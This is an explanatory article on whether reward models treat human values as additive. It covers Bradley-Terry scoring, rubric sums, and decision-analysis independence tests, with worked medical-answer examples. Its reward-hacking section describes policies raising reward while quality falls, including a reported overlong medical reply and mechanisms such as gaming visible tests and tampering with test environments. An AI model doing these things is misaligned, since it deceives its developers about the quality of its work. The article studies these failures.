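# Do reward models treat human values as separable? Independence tests, reward hacking and value trade-offs

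## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to treat values as separable?

A reward model is a model or scoring procedure that gives an AI system's output a number, and the system is then trained to raise that number. Developers of language models, the text-writing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on reward models most where no program can check the answer. A compiler can check whether code runs, but no similar tool can check whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate and clear enough to act on. A person or another model has to judge the reply, and that judgement has to be converted into a number.

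Such a reply can be good or bad in several ways at once. Decision analysts, who study how to choose among such options, call each of these ways an attribute. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, defines an attribute as a scale for how far an objective has been achieved. Accuracy, safety and clarity are all attributes in this sense. The word "value" is more ambiguous. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the main training method, points out that it means a moral principle in discussions of alignment and a numerical estimate of future reward in the mathematics of training.

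Treating values as separable means assuming that a gain on one attribute is worth the same regardless of the levels of the others. If that holds, a designer can score each attribute separately and add up the scores.

### From choices to a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A statistical model from 1952, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns the picks into scores. It gives every answer a hidden strength *r* and assumes that the stronger answer usually wins, though not always:

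$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \text{sigmoid}(r(a) - r(b)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, each side is equally likely to win. If *a* leads by 1 point, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, about 95%. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and its answer. They then train the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log sigmoid(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all the pairs. A pair adds about 0.13 to this loss if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so the network learns mostly from the pairs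 it gets wrong. The reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach later models followed, had training data covering about 33,000 prompts. People ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs for each.

Next comes the policy, which is the AI model that developers train against the reward. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws one. Training samples answers, scores them with *r*, and shifts probability towards the ones that score well. Lambert writes the goal as

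$$\max_{\text{policy}} \; \mathbb{E}[r(\text{answer})] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

The first term is the average reward over the answers the policy gives. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily to penalise that movement. Without a penalty of this kind, training can over-optimise the score. Current training methods have more steps and use several kinds of reward, but the optimiser still needs a number for each answer. For example, the last stage for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with learned reward models for general preferences.

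### Rubrics and aggregation

A learned reward model scores the whole text without recording how much of the score came from accuracy and how much from tone. A rubric lists such qualities separately in a written checklist. Each item is a criterion, and a second language model usually judges whether the output meets it. Aggregation is the rule that combines these verdicts into one reward.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), an experimental paper on medical and other rubrics, gives the standard rule. Every criterion *i* has a weight *w* and a verdict *s* of 1 or 0, and the reward is

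$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

cut off below 0 and above 1. A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid.

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted, 2 for explaining possible causes and 1 for plain wording. An answer that says only "call an ambulance now" scores 5 out of 10, or 0.5, if a strict judge gives it no point for wording. An answer that asks how long the pain has lasted and explains the causes in plain words, but never mentions an ambulance, also scores 0.5, though most doctors would not rate the two answers as equally good.

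*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) contrasts this "explicit" aggregation with an "implicit" kind, in which the judge reads the whole checklist and returns an overall score. Summing or averaging is still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

### When values add up and when they do not

A smaller example shows what we assume when we use the sum. A medical answer can be correct or wrong, and clear or unclear, so there are four kinds of answer. The table shows two ways to value them on a scale from 0 to 10.

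| | Additive values: unclear | Additive values: clear | Interacting values: unclear | Interacting values: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The left-hand pair of columns is additive, meaning that each score is a sum of terms that each depend on one attribute. A correct answer gets 6 points and a clear answer gets 4, so clarity adds 4 points whether or not the answer is correct.

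In the right-hand pair, clarity adds value only when the answer is correct. No sum can produce these four numbers, because a sum must add the same amount for clarity in both rows, and here the amounts are 0 and 4. The interaction is the part of an outcome's value that no sum of single-attribute terms can reproduce. With two yes-or-no attributes, it can be checked by adding the values of the outcome with both attributes and the outcome with neither, then subtracting the other two values. The additive values give 10 + 0 − 6 − 4 = 0, and the interacting ones give 10 + 0 − 6 − 0 = 4.

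If all four answers count equally, the sum with the smallest squared error assigns −1 and 1 to the wrong answers and 7 and 9 to the correct ones. Each score is off by only one point, but the sum adds 2 points for clarity whether the answer is right or wrong. That is 2 points too many for a wrong answer and 2 too few for a correct one.

Correctness and clarity are complements in the interacting columns because more of one makes the other worth more. Two attributes are substitutes if more of one makes the other worth less. Changing the 10 to a 7 in the additive columns would make correctness and clarity substitutes, since clarity would then add 4 points to a wrong answer but only 1 to a correct one. That would be an odd way to judge medical advice, but substitutes are fairly common elsewhere. For example, when two sentences give the same warning, the second adds little.

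Two criteria are strong complements when one is a prerequisite for the other. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics in which one criterion deserves credit only if another is met, but a plain sum credits it regardless. The interacting columns show the simplest case of this dependence.

A linear score is a special case of an additive score. It is a weighted sum of the raw attribute levels, so one attribute always makes up for another at a fixed rate. An additive score can first transform each attribute's level, for instance by counting the tenth correct fact for less than the first. The two are equivalent for yes-or-no attributes, but the difference matters on graded scales, and writers often fail to distinguish them. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, calls the weighted sum *w*ₓ*x* + *w*ᵧ*y*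 an "additive value function" and objects to it using the example of wealth and air, where the money that would compensate someone for losing some air depends on how much air is left.

That example rules out a linear score but not, by itself, an additive one. If the score is wealth plus the logarithm of air, it is still a sum, and each lost litre lowers it by more as air runs short. But no such sum can represent the fact that money loses its use to a person who cannot breathe. Abbas's other example, a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, is harder to represent as a sum because how thick someone wants the peanut butter depends on how thick the jelly is. So some of the evidence against adding scores is only evidence against linear scores, a problem a designer could fix by rescaling the scores before summing them.

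This complaint about reward models is often confused with another. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, objects that a single number has to stand for helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, base a theory of training failures on that compression. But a single score does not have to be computed as a sum. The interacting columns in the table also give each answer a single number, and a reward model could in principle capture every interaction there.

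### Lotteries and expected utility

Ranking the four answers is not enough for training, because a policy can give different answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, the policy is in effect a lottery, a gamble with stated probabilities over outcomes. Comparing lotteries requires numerical scores that can be meaningfully averaged.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied them in the 1940s. They proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries obey a few rules of consistency, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Abbas explains these utilities on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. An outcome has utility 0.6 if the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the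 best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. Dividing the table's entries by 10 puts them on this scale. Someone with either set of values would be indifferent between a correct but unclear answer and a gamble with a 60% chance of a perfect answer and a 40% chance of the worst one.

Suppose one policy always gives correct but unclear answers, while another always writes clearly but is correct half the time. On the additive values, the first averages 6 and the second averages (10 + 4) / 2 = 7, so training favours the second. On the interacting values, the first still averages 6 but the second averages (10 + 0) / 2 = 5, so training favours the first.

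Training maximises average reward, so it treats *r* as a utility, but the Bradley-Terry score does not quite justify this. A large gap between two scores means that judges agree about which answer is better, and they may agree almost unanimously about something trivial, such as a spelling mistake. Abbas warns that averaging some other score in place of a utility breaks one of the consistency rules. Lambert goes further and argues that the rules hardly apply to preference data, because people's preferences drift while they label and depend on how a comparison is framed. Both objections would apply even if human values were perfectly additive.

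### Reward hacking and three questions

Reward hacking means raising the reward while the quality its designers meant it to measure stalls or falls. Wang and colleagues cite a stricter definition from Joar Skalse and colleagues, under which that quality has to fall.

The two policies above show how an additive reward could lead to reward hacking. If the designers hold the interacting values but the reward uses the additive ones, a policy that moves from always correct and unclear to always clear and half correct raises its reward from 6 to 7 while the true value drops from 6 to 5. A policy that only makes its wrong answers clear gains 4 points of reward on each, but the true value stays the same, which is the milder kind of reward hacking.

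*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports what looks like a real example of this. After training on a summed medical rubric, a policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case. One criterion was that the referral to a doctor not be buried in verbose text.

Not every case of reward hacking fits this explanation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists several mechanisms under the term, including exploiting errors in a learned reward, gaming visible test cases, tampering with the test environment, and neglecting unmeasured qualities. A policy that rewrites its own tests would do so under any aggregation rule. If the rubric omits an attribute, a better way of combining the others may not make up for the omission.

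Whether separability matters for AI training therefore depends on three questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others:

- Do reward models in fact assume that values are separable? A rubric with a weighted sum does so openly. For a neural network that reads the whole answer, someone has to look.
- Do human values satisfy the assumption? The interacting columns seem natural for medical advice, but that is an intuition about one example, and people may be closer to additive elsewhere.
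- Does the mismatch cause the failures that researchers have observed?

The last is the hardest, because a mismatch can be harmless. Both sets of values in the table rank the correct and clear answer highest, so a policy that could always produce that answer would end up doing so under either. The sum causes harm when the policy finds it hard to be correct but easy to be clear.

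## How do decision analysts test whether attributes are independent?

Decision analysts test whether attributes are independent by asking a person to choose between a few carefully matched options. From the choices, the analyst learns which of three independence conditions hold, each stronger than the last. Analysts have worked with these conditions since the 1960s and have proved what form a person's utility function must take when each one holds. The tests are more reliable than intuition for questions such as whether clarity is worth more in a correct answer than in a wrong one. Many people would say it is, but a rubric designer may disagree.

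### Three conditions of increasing strength

Preferential independence is the weakest condition, and it concerns only outcomes that are certain. An attribute satisfies it if the ranking of its levels stays the same wherever the other attributes are fixed. Money usually satisfies it, because most people prefer more money whether they are healthy or ill. The peanut butter in Abbas's sandwich example may not, because changing the jelly can change whether a thick or thin layer of peanut butter is better.

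A group of attributes can also be preferentially independent if trade-offs within the group do not depend on anything outside it. Salary and holiday form such a group for a job seeker who would need the same extra pay to make up for a lost week of holiday whether the commute was short or long. If every group has this property and at least three attributes matter, some sum of terms, one for each attribute, ranks all the sure outcomes correctly. According to Fishburn's (1968) survey, *Utility Theory*, the economist Gérard Debreu proved this under some technical assumptions.

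Utility independence, which Keeney introduced in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971), extends the requirement to lotteries. The person's ranking of lotteries over an attribute must stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. Utility independence implies preferential independence, as Keeney points out in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (1976), because a sure outcome is a lottery with one possible result, but the reverse does not hold.

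Abbas's example of a cancer patient shows the difference between preferential and utility independence. The patient cares about quality of life, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about having up to $1 million to spend. More money is better at every quality of life above zero, so money is preferentially independent over that range. At the best quality of life, the patient is neutral about financial risk and prefers a 55% chance of $1 million (otherwise nothing) to a certain $500,000. At a quality of life of 0.2, however, a certain $500,000 is as good as a 58% chance of $1 million under Abbas's formula, so the patient prefers it to the 55% chance. Because the patient's ranking of the two options depends on quality of life, money is not utility independent.

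When an attribute *x* is utility independent of the other attributes *y*, the utility function has the form

$$u(x, y) = f(y) + g(y)\,h(x), \quad g(y) > 0$$

Here *h* is the person's utility curve for *x*. Changing *y* can shift the curve up or down and stretch it, but cannot otherwise change its shape. *x* can be utility independent of *y* even if *y* is not utility independent of *x*. For example, a person might prefer clear answers when they are correct but be indifferent to clarity when they are wrong. Correctness is then utility independent of clarity, since being correct is always better, but clarity is not utility independent of correctness, because the preference for clarity depends on whether the answer is correct.

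Additive independence, the strongest condition, requires the ranking of lotteries to depend only on each attribute's own probabilities, not on how the attributes are paired. Fishburn illustrates it with dinner on two nights. One lottery gives a 50% chance of steak on both nights and a 50% chance of lobster on both. The other gives a 50% chance of steak then lobster and a 50% chance of lobster then steak. The chance of steak on each night is 50% under both lotteries, so additive independence requires indifference. Someone who likes variety prefers the second lottery, and that preference is not irrational. Fishburn calls the condition "definitely a simplifying assumption", because no common-sense argument supports it in every situation.

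Fishburn proved in 1965 that if a person's preferences obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern rules, and every combination of levels is possible, then additive independence holds exactly when utility is a sum of single-attribute terms. He also showed that 50-50 lotteries are enough to establish it. The argument for two attributes is short. Pick reference levels *x*₀ and *y*₀ and set *u*(*x*₀, *y*₀) = 0. Now offer a 50-50 lottery between (*x*, *y*) and (*x*₀, *y*₀), and another between (*x*, *y*₀) and (*x*₀, *y*). Each level appears with the same probability in both, so the person must be indifferent. Doubling the two expected utilities and setting them equal gives

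$$u(x, y) = u(x, y_0) + u(x_0, y)$$

which is a sum of one term in *x* and one in *y*.

Additive independence guarantees a utility function only if the preferences also follow the von Neumann-Morgenstern rules. Suppose someone refuses to accept any loss of safety, however small or unlikely, in return for any gain in clarity. That person can satisfy additive independence, but no single utility number represents their preferences, because any finite weight on safety would allow some trade. Fishburn calls such preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order.

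The table lists the main results. The last column shows how many scaling constants an analyst would need for ten attributes, in addition to one utility curve per attribute.

| Condition | Form that follows | Constants for ten attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Every group is preferentially independent of the rest | Additive ranking of sure outcomes, with no fixed form for lotteries | Not applicable |
| Each single attribute is utility independent of the rest | Multilinear: a separate constant for each attribute and each product of attributes | 1,023 |
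| Every group is utility independent of the rest | Multiplicative or additive | 10 |
| Additive independence | Additive | 10 |

Attributes can be utility independent without being additively independent. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives an example with two yes-or-no attributes, health and wealth. Being healthy and wealthy has utility 5, being only healthy has 2, being only wealthy has 1, and being neither has 0. Each attribute is therefore better to have whether or not the other is present. Because each has only two levels, a lottery over one attribute is just a probability of having it, and a higher probability is always preferred. Each attribute is therefore utility independent of the other.

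Additive independence fails, though. It would require two lotteries to have the same expected utility whenever both offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth. But a lottery that makes all four combinations equally likely has an expected utility of 2, while one that gives both health and wealth half the time, and neither otherwise, has an expected utility of 2.5. Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, notes that lowering the utility of having both from 5 to 3 makes the attributes additive. Additive independence depends on the exact utility values, whereas utility independence depends only on which options are preferred.

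### The paired-lottery test

The standard test of additive independence is a simpler version of that comparison. An analyst offers two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin. For a medical answer that can be correct or wrong and clear or unclear, they would be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | Correct and clear | Wrong and unclear |
| Lottery B | Correct but unclear | Wrong but clear |

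Each lottery gives a 50% chance of a correct answer and a 50% chance of a clear one. They differ only in the pairing. Indifference between A and B means that the two attributes are additive, at least at these levels. A person who prefers A treats them as complements, and a person who prefers B treats them as substitutes. This follows from the difference in expected utility, which is half the interaction:

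$$E[u(A)] - E[u(B)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,u(\text{both}) + u(\text{neither}) - u(\text{first only}) - u(\text{second only})\,]$$

With the additive values in the earlier table of medical answers, both lotteries average 5, because 10 + 0 equals 6 + 4. With the interacting values, lottery A still averages 5, but lottery B averages 3.

When each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the utility function has a form with only two free constants:

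$$u = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\,u_1 u_2$$

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the utilities of the two attributes, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The constant *k*₁ is the utility of the outcome with the first attribute at its best and the second at its worst. An analyst measures it like any other utility, with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The last coefficient is set so that the best outcome has a utility of 1, and it also measures the interaction between the attributes.

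| *k*₁ and *k*₂ | Coefficient on the product | Lottery A | Lottery B | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 each | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Complements |
| 0.5 each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Additive |
| 0.7 each | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Substitutes |

Lottery A is worth 0.5 because it gives an even chance of the top and the bottom of the scale. Lottery B is worth the average of *k*₁ and *k*₂. The analyst can measure the interaction by changing the odds in A until the person has no preference between the two lotteries. If that happens when A gives a 30% chance of the best outcome, then *k*₁ + *k*₂ is 0.6 and the interaction is 0.4.

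On graded attributes, one pair of lotteries over the extreme levels is enough only if utility independence holds. Take two attributes *x* and *y* that run from 0 to 1, with utility

$$u = \frac{x + y}{2} + 2x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$$

The second term is zero whenever either attribute is at an extreme, so a person with this utility function is indifferent between A and B. But if the analyst uses 0.5 as the better level instead of 1, the interaction is 0.125. *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences* (von Winterfeldt, 1976) therefore presents a flow chart in which the test for utility independence comes before the paired lotteries. Von Winterfeldt calls the condition that the paired lotteries test "marginality", and notes that other writers call it "value independence" or "additive independence".

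### What independence does not mean here

Additive independence is about what attributes are worth together, though a data analyst might take "independent" to mean that their scores are uncorrelated. Good writers tend to be both accurate and clear, so accuracy and clarity scores may be strongly correlated even if clarity is worth the same in right and wrong answers. Finding no correlation in a set of answers also doesn't show that a sum is the right way to score them.

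The two ideas do meet in the expected utility of a lottery. For two yes-or-no attributes with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and covariance *c*, which measures how much they tend to occur together, the formula is

$$E[u] = k_1 p_1 + k_2 p_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)(p_1 p_2 + c)$$

The covariance is 0.25 in lottery A and −0.25 in lottery B. It affects expected utility only through the coefficient on the product, which is zero when values are additive, so a person with additive values does not care about correlation.

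Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook, the standard work on these methods, compares the role of utility independence to that of probabilistic independence in probability theory. Shoham argues that this comparison is misleading because the two have fundamentally different properties. One difference is that probabilistic independence is always mutual, whereas one attribute can be utility independent of another without the reverse being true.

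The independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern is a separate condition, one of the consistency rules behind expected utility. If someone prefers lottery P to lottery Q, the axiom requires them to prefer a mixture of P with a third lottery R to a mixture of Q with R in the same proportions. Fishburn and Wakker, in *Independence Condition for Preferences*, call it the most central idea in the theory of risk since the middle of the twentieth century. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state the axiom explicitly. According to Fishburn and Wakker, Edmond Malinvaud showed in 1952 that their set-up already contained it, because they mixed classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries.

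An example in HET Website's *The Early Debates* shows why the axiom allows complements. Someone prefers a Paris ticket to a London ticket. One travel agency offers an 80% chance of the Paris ticket, and another offers an 80% chance of the London ticket. Both offer a 20% chance of vouchers for London theatres instead. The person has no reason to prefer the London agency, even though the vouchers go well with a London ticket, because a customer receives either a ticket or the vouchers, never both. The axiom covers prizes that exclude each other, so it doesn't rule out complements, which are things a person has at the same time.

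von Winterfeldt makes the difference visible by writing a gamble as a grid. His example pays gasoline, in gallons, and ground beef, in pounds, on the toss of a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 10 | 0 |
| Ground beef | 8 | 0 |

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom applies to the columns. It requires that if two gambles have the same outcome on tails, the choice between them depends only on what happens on heads. Additive independence applies to the rows, and requires that moving the 8 pounds of beef from heads to tails makes no difference. A person can obey the column rule and still care about which items appear together in a column. In AI training, an optimiser that maximises average reward obeys the column rule whether or not the reward is additive.

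### More than two attributes

When each of three attributes is utility independent of the other two, the multilinear form has three single-attribute terms, three products of two attributes, and one product of all three. Each of these seven terms has its own constant. Because each added attribute roughly doubles the number of constants, few analysts could specify them all for ten attributes.

If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, a single extra constant *k* determines all the interactions:

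$$1 + k\,u = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + k\,k_i u_i)$$

The constant *kᵢ* is the utility of having attribute *i* at its best and every other attribute at its worst. Setting every *uᵢ* to 1 gives the equation for *k*, 1 + *k* = ∏(1 + *k kᵢ*). If the *kᵢ* add up to less than 1, *k* is positive and the attributes are complements. If they add up to more than 1, *k* lies between −1 and 0 and the attributes are substitutes. If they add up to exactly 1, *k* is zero and the additive form replaces the product. In the two-attribute examples, *k* is about 4.4 when both constants are 0.3 and about −0.8 when both are 0.7.

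For three attributes with constants of 0.2 each, *k* is about 2.81. Each attribute alone then contributes 0.2, each pair adds 0.112, and having all three adds another 0.063. These contributions sum to 1, the value of the best outcome. The combinations account for 40% of that value, which a plain sum with weights of 0.2 would miss.

The multiplicative form is convenient, but its single *k* has only one sign, so the attributes must be all complements or all substitutes. A medical answer might give the same warning in two sentences and the correct dose in a third. The two warnings are substitutes for each other, but either may be a complement to the dose. Unlike the multiplicative form, the multilinear form can represent both relationships at once.

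Abbas describes an extreme case that he calls attribute dominance, in which an outcome is as bad as possible whenever any one attribute is at its minimum. Having only some of the attributes then has zero utility. For yes-or-no attributes, the utility function reduces to their product. This is the same result as conjunctive aggregation, where a group of criteria earns credit only if all of them are met.

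Analysts don't have to check every group of attributes for utility independence, because most of the checks are redundant. This matters because even ten attributes form 1,022 groups, leaving out the empty group and the full set. Keeney's 1976 paper proves that if two groups overlap and each is utility independent of the remaining attributes, five other groups must be as well. Suppose the attributes are accuracy, safety, clarity and tone. If accuracy and safety are utility independent as a pair, and so are safety and clarity, then so are accuracy and clarity as a pair, all three together, and each of the three alone.

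*Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) shows that analysts can use as few checks as there are attributes. With ten attributes, the analyst can pick one, say accuracy, and check that it is utility independent of the other nine. The analyst then pairs accuracy with each of those nine in turn and checks that the pair is preferentially independent of the remaining eight. Each check uses questions about either a trade-off between two attributes or a lottery over one, which people can reasonably be expected to answer.

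### Why the scale matters

Suppose an outcome is worth 4 if it has two good attributes, 2 if it has only one of them, and 1 if it has neither. The interaction is 4 + 1 − 2 − 2 = 1. If we replace each number with its base-2 logarithm, the values become 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction becomes 2 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0. The ranking of the four outcomes has not changed, so analysts cannot tell which set of numbers is right by asking about sure outcomes.

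Lotteries can reveal an interaction between attributes that choices among sure outcomes do not. If a person's utilities are 4, 2, 2 and 1, lottery A averages 2.5 and lottery B averages 2, so the person prefers A. On the logarithms of those utilities, both lotteries average 1. A sum based on the logarithms therefore predicts all of the person's choices among sure outcomes but wrongly predicts indifference between A and B. Similarly, in the health and wealth example, changing the top value from 5 to 3 removes the interaction without changing the order of the outcomes, so an analyst would have to offer lotteries to tell the two versions apart.

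Some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the ranking of outcomes. If clarity improves correct answers but makes no difference to wrong ones, clear and unclear wrong answers have equal values, while clear correct answers have higher values than unclear ones. Such a rescaling changes neither fact, so clarity still adds value only to correct answers. An analyst can find these interactions without lotteries, because they violate preferential independence.

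A person's attitude to risk is one reason why utility may have a different shape from an additive ranking. Abbas considers someone who values a payment *x* this year and a payment *y* next year at *x* + β*y*, where β discounts the later payment. If the person has a constant aversion to risk, measured by γ, the utility function is

$$u = -e^{-\gamma(x + \beta y)} = -e^{-\gamma x}\,e^{-\gamma\beta y}$$

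The sum is now a product. When β and γ are 1 and each payment is either 0 or 1, Lottery A, which pays both or neither, has an expected utility of about −0.57. Lottery B, which always pays exactly one, has a utility of about −0.37, so the person prefers B. The payments count as substitutes even though neither makes the other less useful, because the person dislikes the risk of ending up with nothing. Preferring B can therefore reflect caution rather than a belief that the attributes duplicate each other, though the reason does not matter for choosing between lotteries.

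*Double-Exponential Utility Functions* explains that when utility is a transformation of an additive value, as in this example, and the two attributes are utility independent of each other, the transformation must be linear or exponential. A linear transformation gives the additive form and an exponential one gives the multiplicative form. Other attitudes to risk break utility independence. For example, a person with the logarithmic utility log(*x* + β*y*) ranks sure payments by an additive value, but neither form fits their choices among lotteries.

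Fishburn warns that strength of preference and choices among gambles can give different scales, so asking people how strongly they prefer one thing to another does not get around the problem. Someone might feel that going from $10,000 to $30,000 is at least as big an improvement as going from nothing to $10,000. On that scale, an even chance of $30,000 or nothing should be at least as good as a certain $10,000, but the same person may still prefer the certain $10,000. The Bradley-Terry scores of reward models are not utilities either, so an interaction between attributes in those scores does not necessarily mean that the attributes interact in anyone's utility.

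### Tests based on trade-offs

Lotteries over several attributes are hard to think about, so researchers have looked for tests that use trade-offs instead. These tests come mainly from conjoint measurement, a theory of how to build a scale for each attribute from choices between combinations of attributes.

The basic tool is the standard sequence, a series of levels equally far apart in value. To build one for salary, an analyst might compare raises with two extra days of holiday. Suppose a job with $50,000 and 22 days of holiday is as good as one with $52,000 and 20 days, and a job with $52,000 and 22 days is as good as one with $55,000 and 20 days. If values are additive, the steps from $50,000 to $52,000 and from $52,000 to $55,000 are worth the same, since each makes up for losing the same two days. The analyst can then repeat the exercise with a shorter commute in place of the extra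 holiday. If the first step again runs from $50,000 to $52,000, the second should again end at $55,000.

A related check is called cancellation. Suppose a person finds (*a*, *q*) no better than (*b*, *r*), and (*b*, *p*) no better than (*c*, *q*). If values add up, we can add the two comparisons and cancel *b* and *q*, which appear on both sides, so (*a*, *p*) should be no better than (*c*, *r*). Duncan Luce and John Tukey used this condition in their theorem for two attributes, where preferential independence is not enough. The theorem also requires attributes with a rich range of levels. According to Fishburn, Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes showed that no fixed number of cancellation conditions is enough to guarantee that values add up for all finite sets of outcomes.

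All these checks concern sure outcomes, so passing them shows only that some additive ranking exists. In *Utility independence of multiattribute utility theory is equivalent to standard sequence invariance*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2011) adapt standard sequences to risky choices to test utility independence. They apply the method to health, where the attributes are a health state and the number of years a person lives in it.

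Bleichrodt and colleagues' method could work as follows. A coin toss gives years in full health on heads and years with back pain on tails. The analyst lowers the prize on heads from 35 years to 30 and asks how many more years on tails would make up for it. Repeating the question from each new answer gives a sequence of durations equally spaced in utility. The analyst then builds a second sequence for a different condition, such as deafness, with the same first two durations. If the third duration differs, the value of extra years depends on the health state in a way that utility independence rules out. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that, given preferential independence and a continuity condition, utility independence holds if such conflicts never arise.

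In a direct test of utility independence, both options have the same health state, and people tend to ignore whatever the options share. That makes them look consistent even when their real preferences are not. The test by Bleichrodt and colleagues reduces this problem because the health state on heads can differ from the one on tails. It also works under many theories of choice other than expected utility.

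Passing this test does not make values additive. Health economists commonly measure the benefit of treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply a weight for quality of life by a value for its length. In this model, years are utility independent of health, but the two are strong complements. For example, the quality weights might be 1 and 0.5, with each duration valued at its number of years. If lottery A gives an equal chance of 20 years at weight 1 or 4 years at weight 0.5, it averages (20 + 2) / 2 = 11 adjusted years. If lottery B gives an equal chance of 20 years at weight 0.5 or 4 years at weight 1, it averages (10 + 4) / 2 = 7.

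An analyst can also use trade-offs to distinguish the additive form from the multiplicative one. *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) shows that two trade-off judgements are enough, however many attributes there are, and presents this as an easier and more reliable alternative to the paired lotteries found in textbooks.

In the two-attribute form, trade-offs can reveal an interaction. The analyst starts with the first attribute at its best level and the second at its worst. The analyst then lowers the first attribute to its midpoint, the level that the person finds as good as an even chance of its best and worst levels, and asks how far the second must rise to make up for the loss. The analyst then repeats the question with the first attribute at its worst level. Both answers are measured on the second attribute's utility scale, from 0 at its worst level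 to 1 at its best. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are equal, the second answer is always 1, while the first is 0.5 if values are additive, 0.3 if both constants are 0.3, and 0.7 if both are 0.7. When values are additive, each half of the loss needs the same compensation. When the attributes are complements, the first half needs less, because the second attribute is worth more while some of the first remains. The analyst still needs lotteries over each attribute separately to find its utility curve.

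### When only some attributes interact

Real values are unlikely to be fully additive, but it is also unlikely that every attribute interacts with every other. Bacchus and Grove study an intermediate condition called conditional additive independence. Two groups of attributes, *X* and *Y*, satisfy it if they are additively independent whenever a third group, *Z*, is held fixed. If the three groups cover all the attributes, this is equivalent to a utility function of the form

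$$u(X, Y, Z) = f(X, Z) + g(Z, Y)$$

For example, clear wording and a link to a source may both be worth more when a medical answer is correct. But among correct answers, the link may be worth the same whether the wording is clear or unclear, and likewise among wrong answers. If so, utility is a sum of two parts, one for correctness and clarity and one for correctness and the link. To test this, an analyst would run the paired lotteries on clarity and the link twice, once for correct answers and once for wrong ones, and check whether the person is indifferent between the lotteries both times.

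Bacchus and Grove represent these relations as a graph in which each attribute is a point and a line joins any two attributes that interact. They prove that every utility function has a graph that shows exactly which conditional independencies hold. Two groups of attributes are conditionally additively independent if every path between them passes through the attributes held fixed. The graph also gives the form of the utility function, which has one term for each cluster of attributes that are all joined to each other.

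Independence can greatly reduce the number of values an analyst needs. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, and without any independence each could need its own value. If the attributes form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbours, nine tables of four values, or 36 numbers, are enough. Bacchus and Grove also prove that if a utility function can be written without an interaction between one pair of attributes, and can also be written without an interaction between another pair, then it can be written without both interactions at once. An analyst can therefore test attributes two at a time and combine the results.

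Redefining the attributes is sometimes simpler than modelling how they interact. Abbas notes that Keeney did this by replacing the original attributes with ones that depend less on each other. For medical answers, a designer might stop scoring correctness and clarity separately and instead score how much true and useful information a typical patient would take away. The person or model doing the scoring still has to account for how correctness and clarity interact, but within a single score.

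## Do people's preferences pass the tests?

People's preferences usually fail the tests, at least when the choices involve risk. Since the early 1970s, researchers have given people versions of the paired-lottery test. Additive independence requires indifference between the two gambles, but most people prefer one. Which one they prefer depends on the attributes and, in one experiment, on whether the attributes were things to gain or lose.

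### The first experiments

According to von Winterfeldt's review, only four experiments before 1976 had any bearing on the question. In the earliest, from 1967, Amos Tversky asked people to name selling prices for combinations of cigarettes and candy, and for gambles on them. A sum of separate values for the cigarettes and the candy described the prices of the sure combinations very well. But the utility curves for sure combinations matched the curves for gambles only if Tversky assumed that people's subjective probabilities did not add up to 1. Von Winterfeldt suggests that the probabilities may instead have added up to 1 and the utility function may not have been additive, since the two sets of curves must have the same shape if utility is additive, but not if it is multiplicative.

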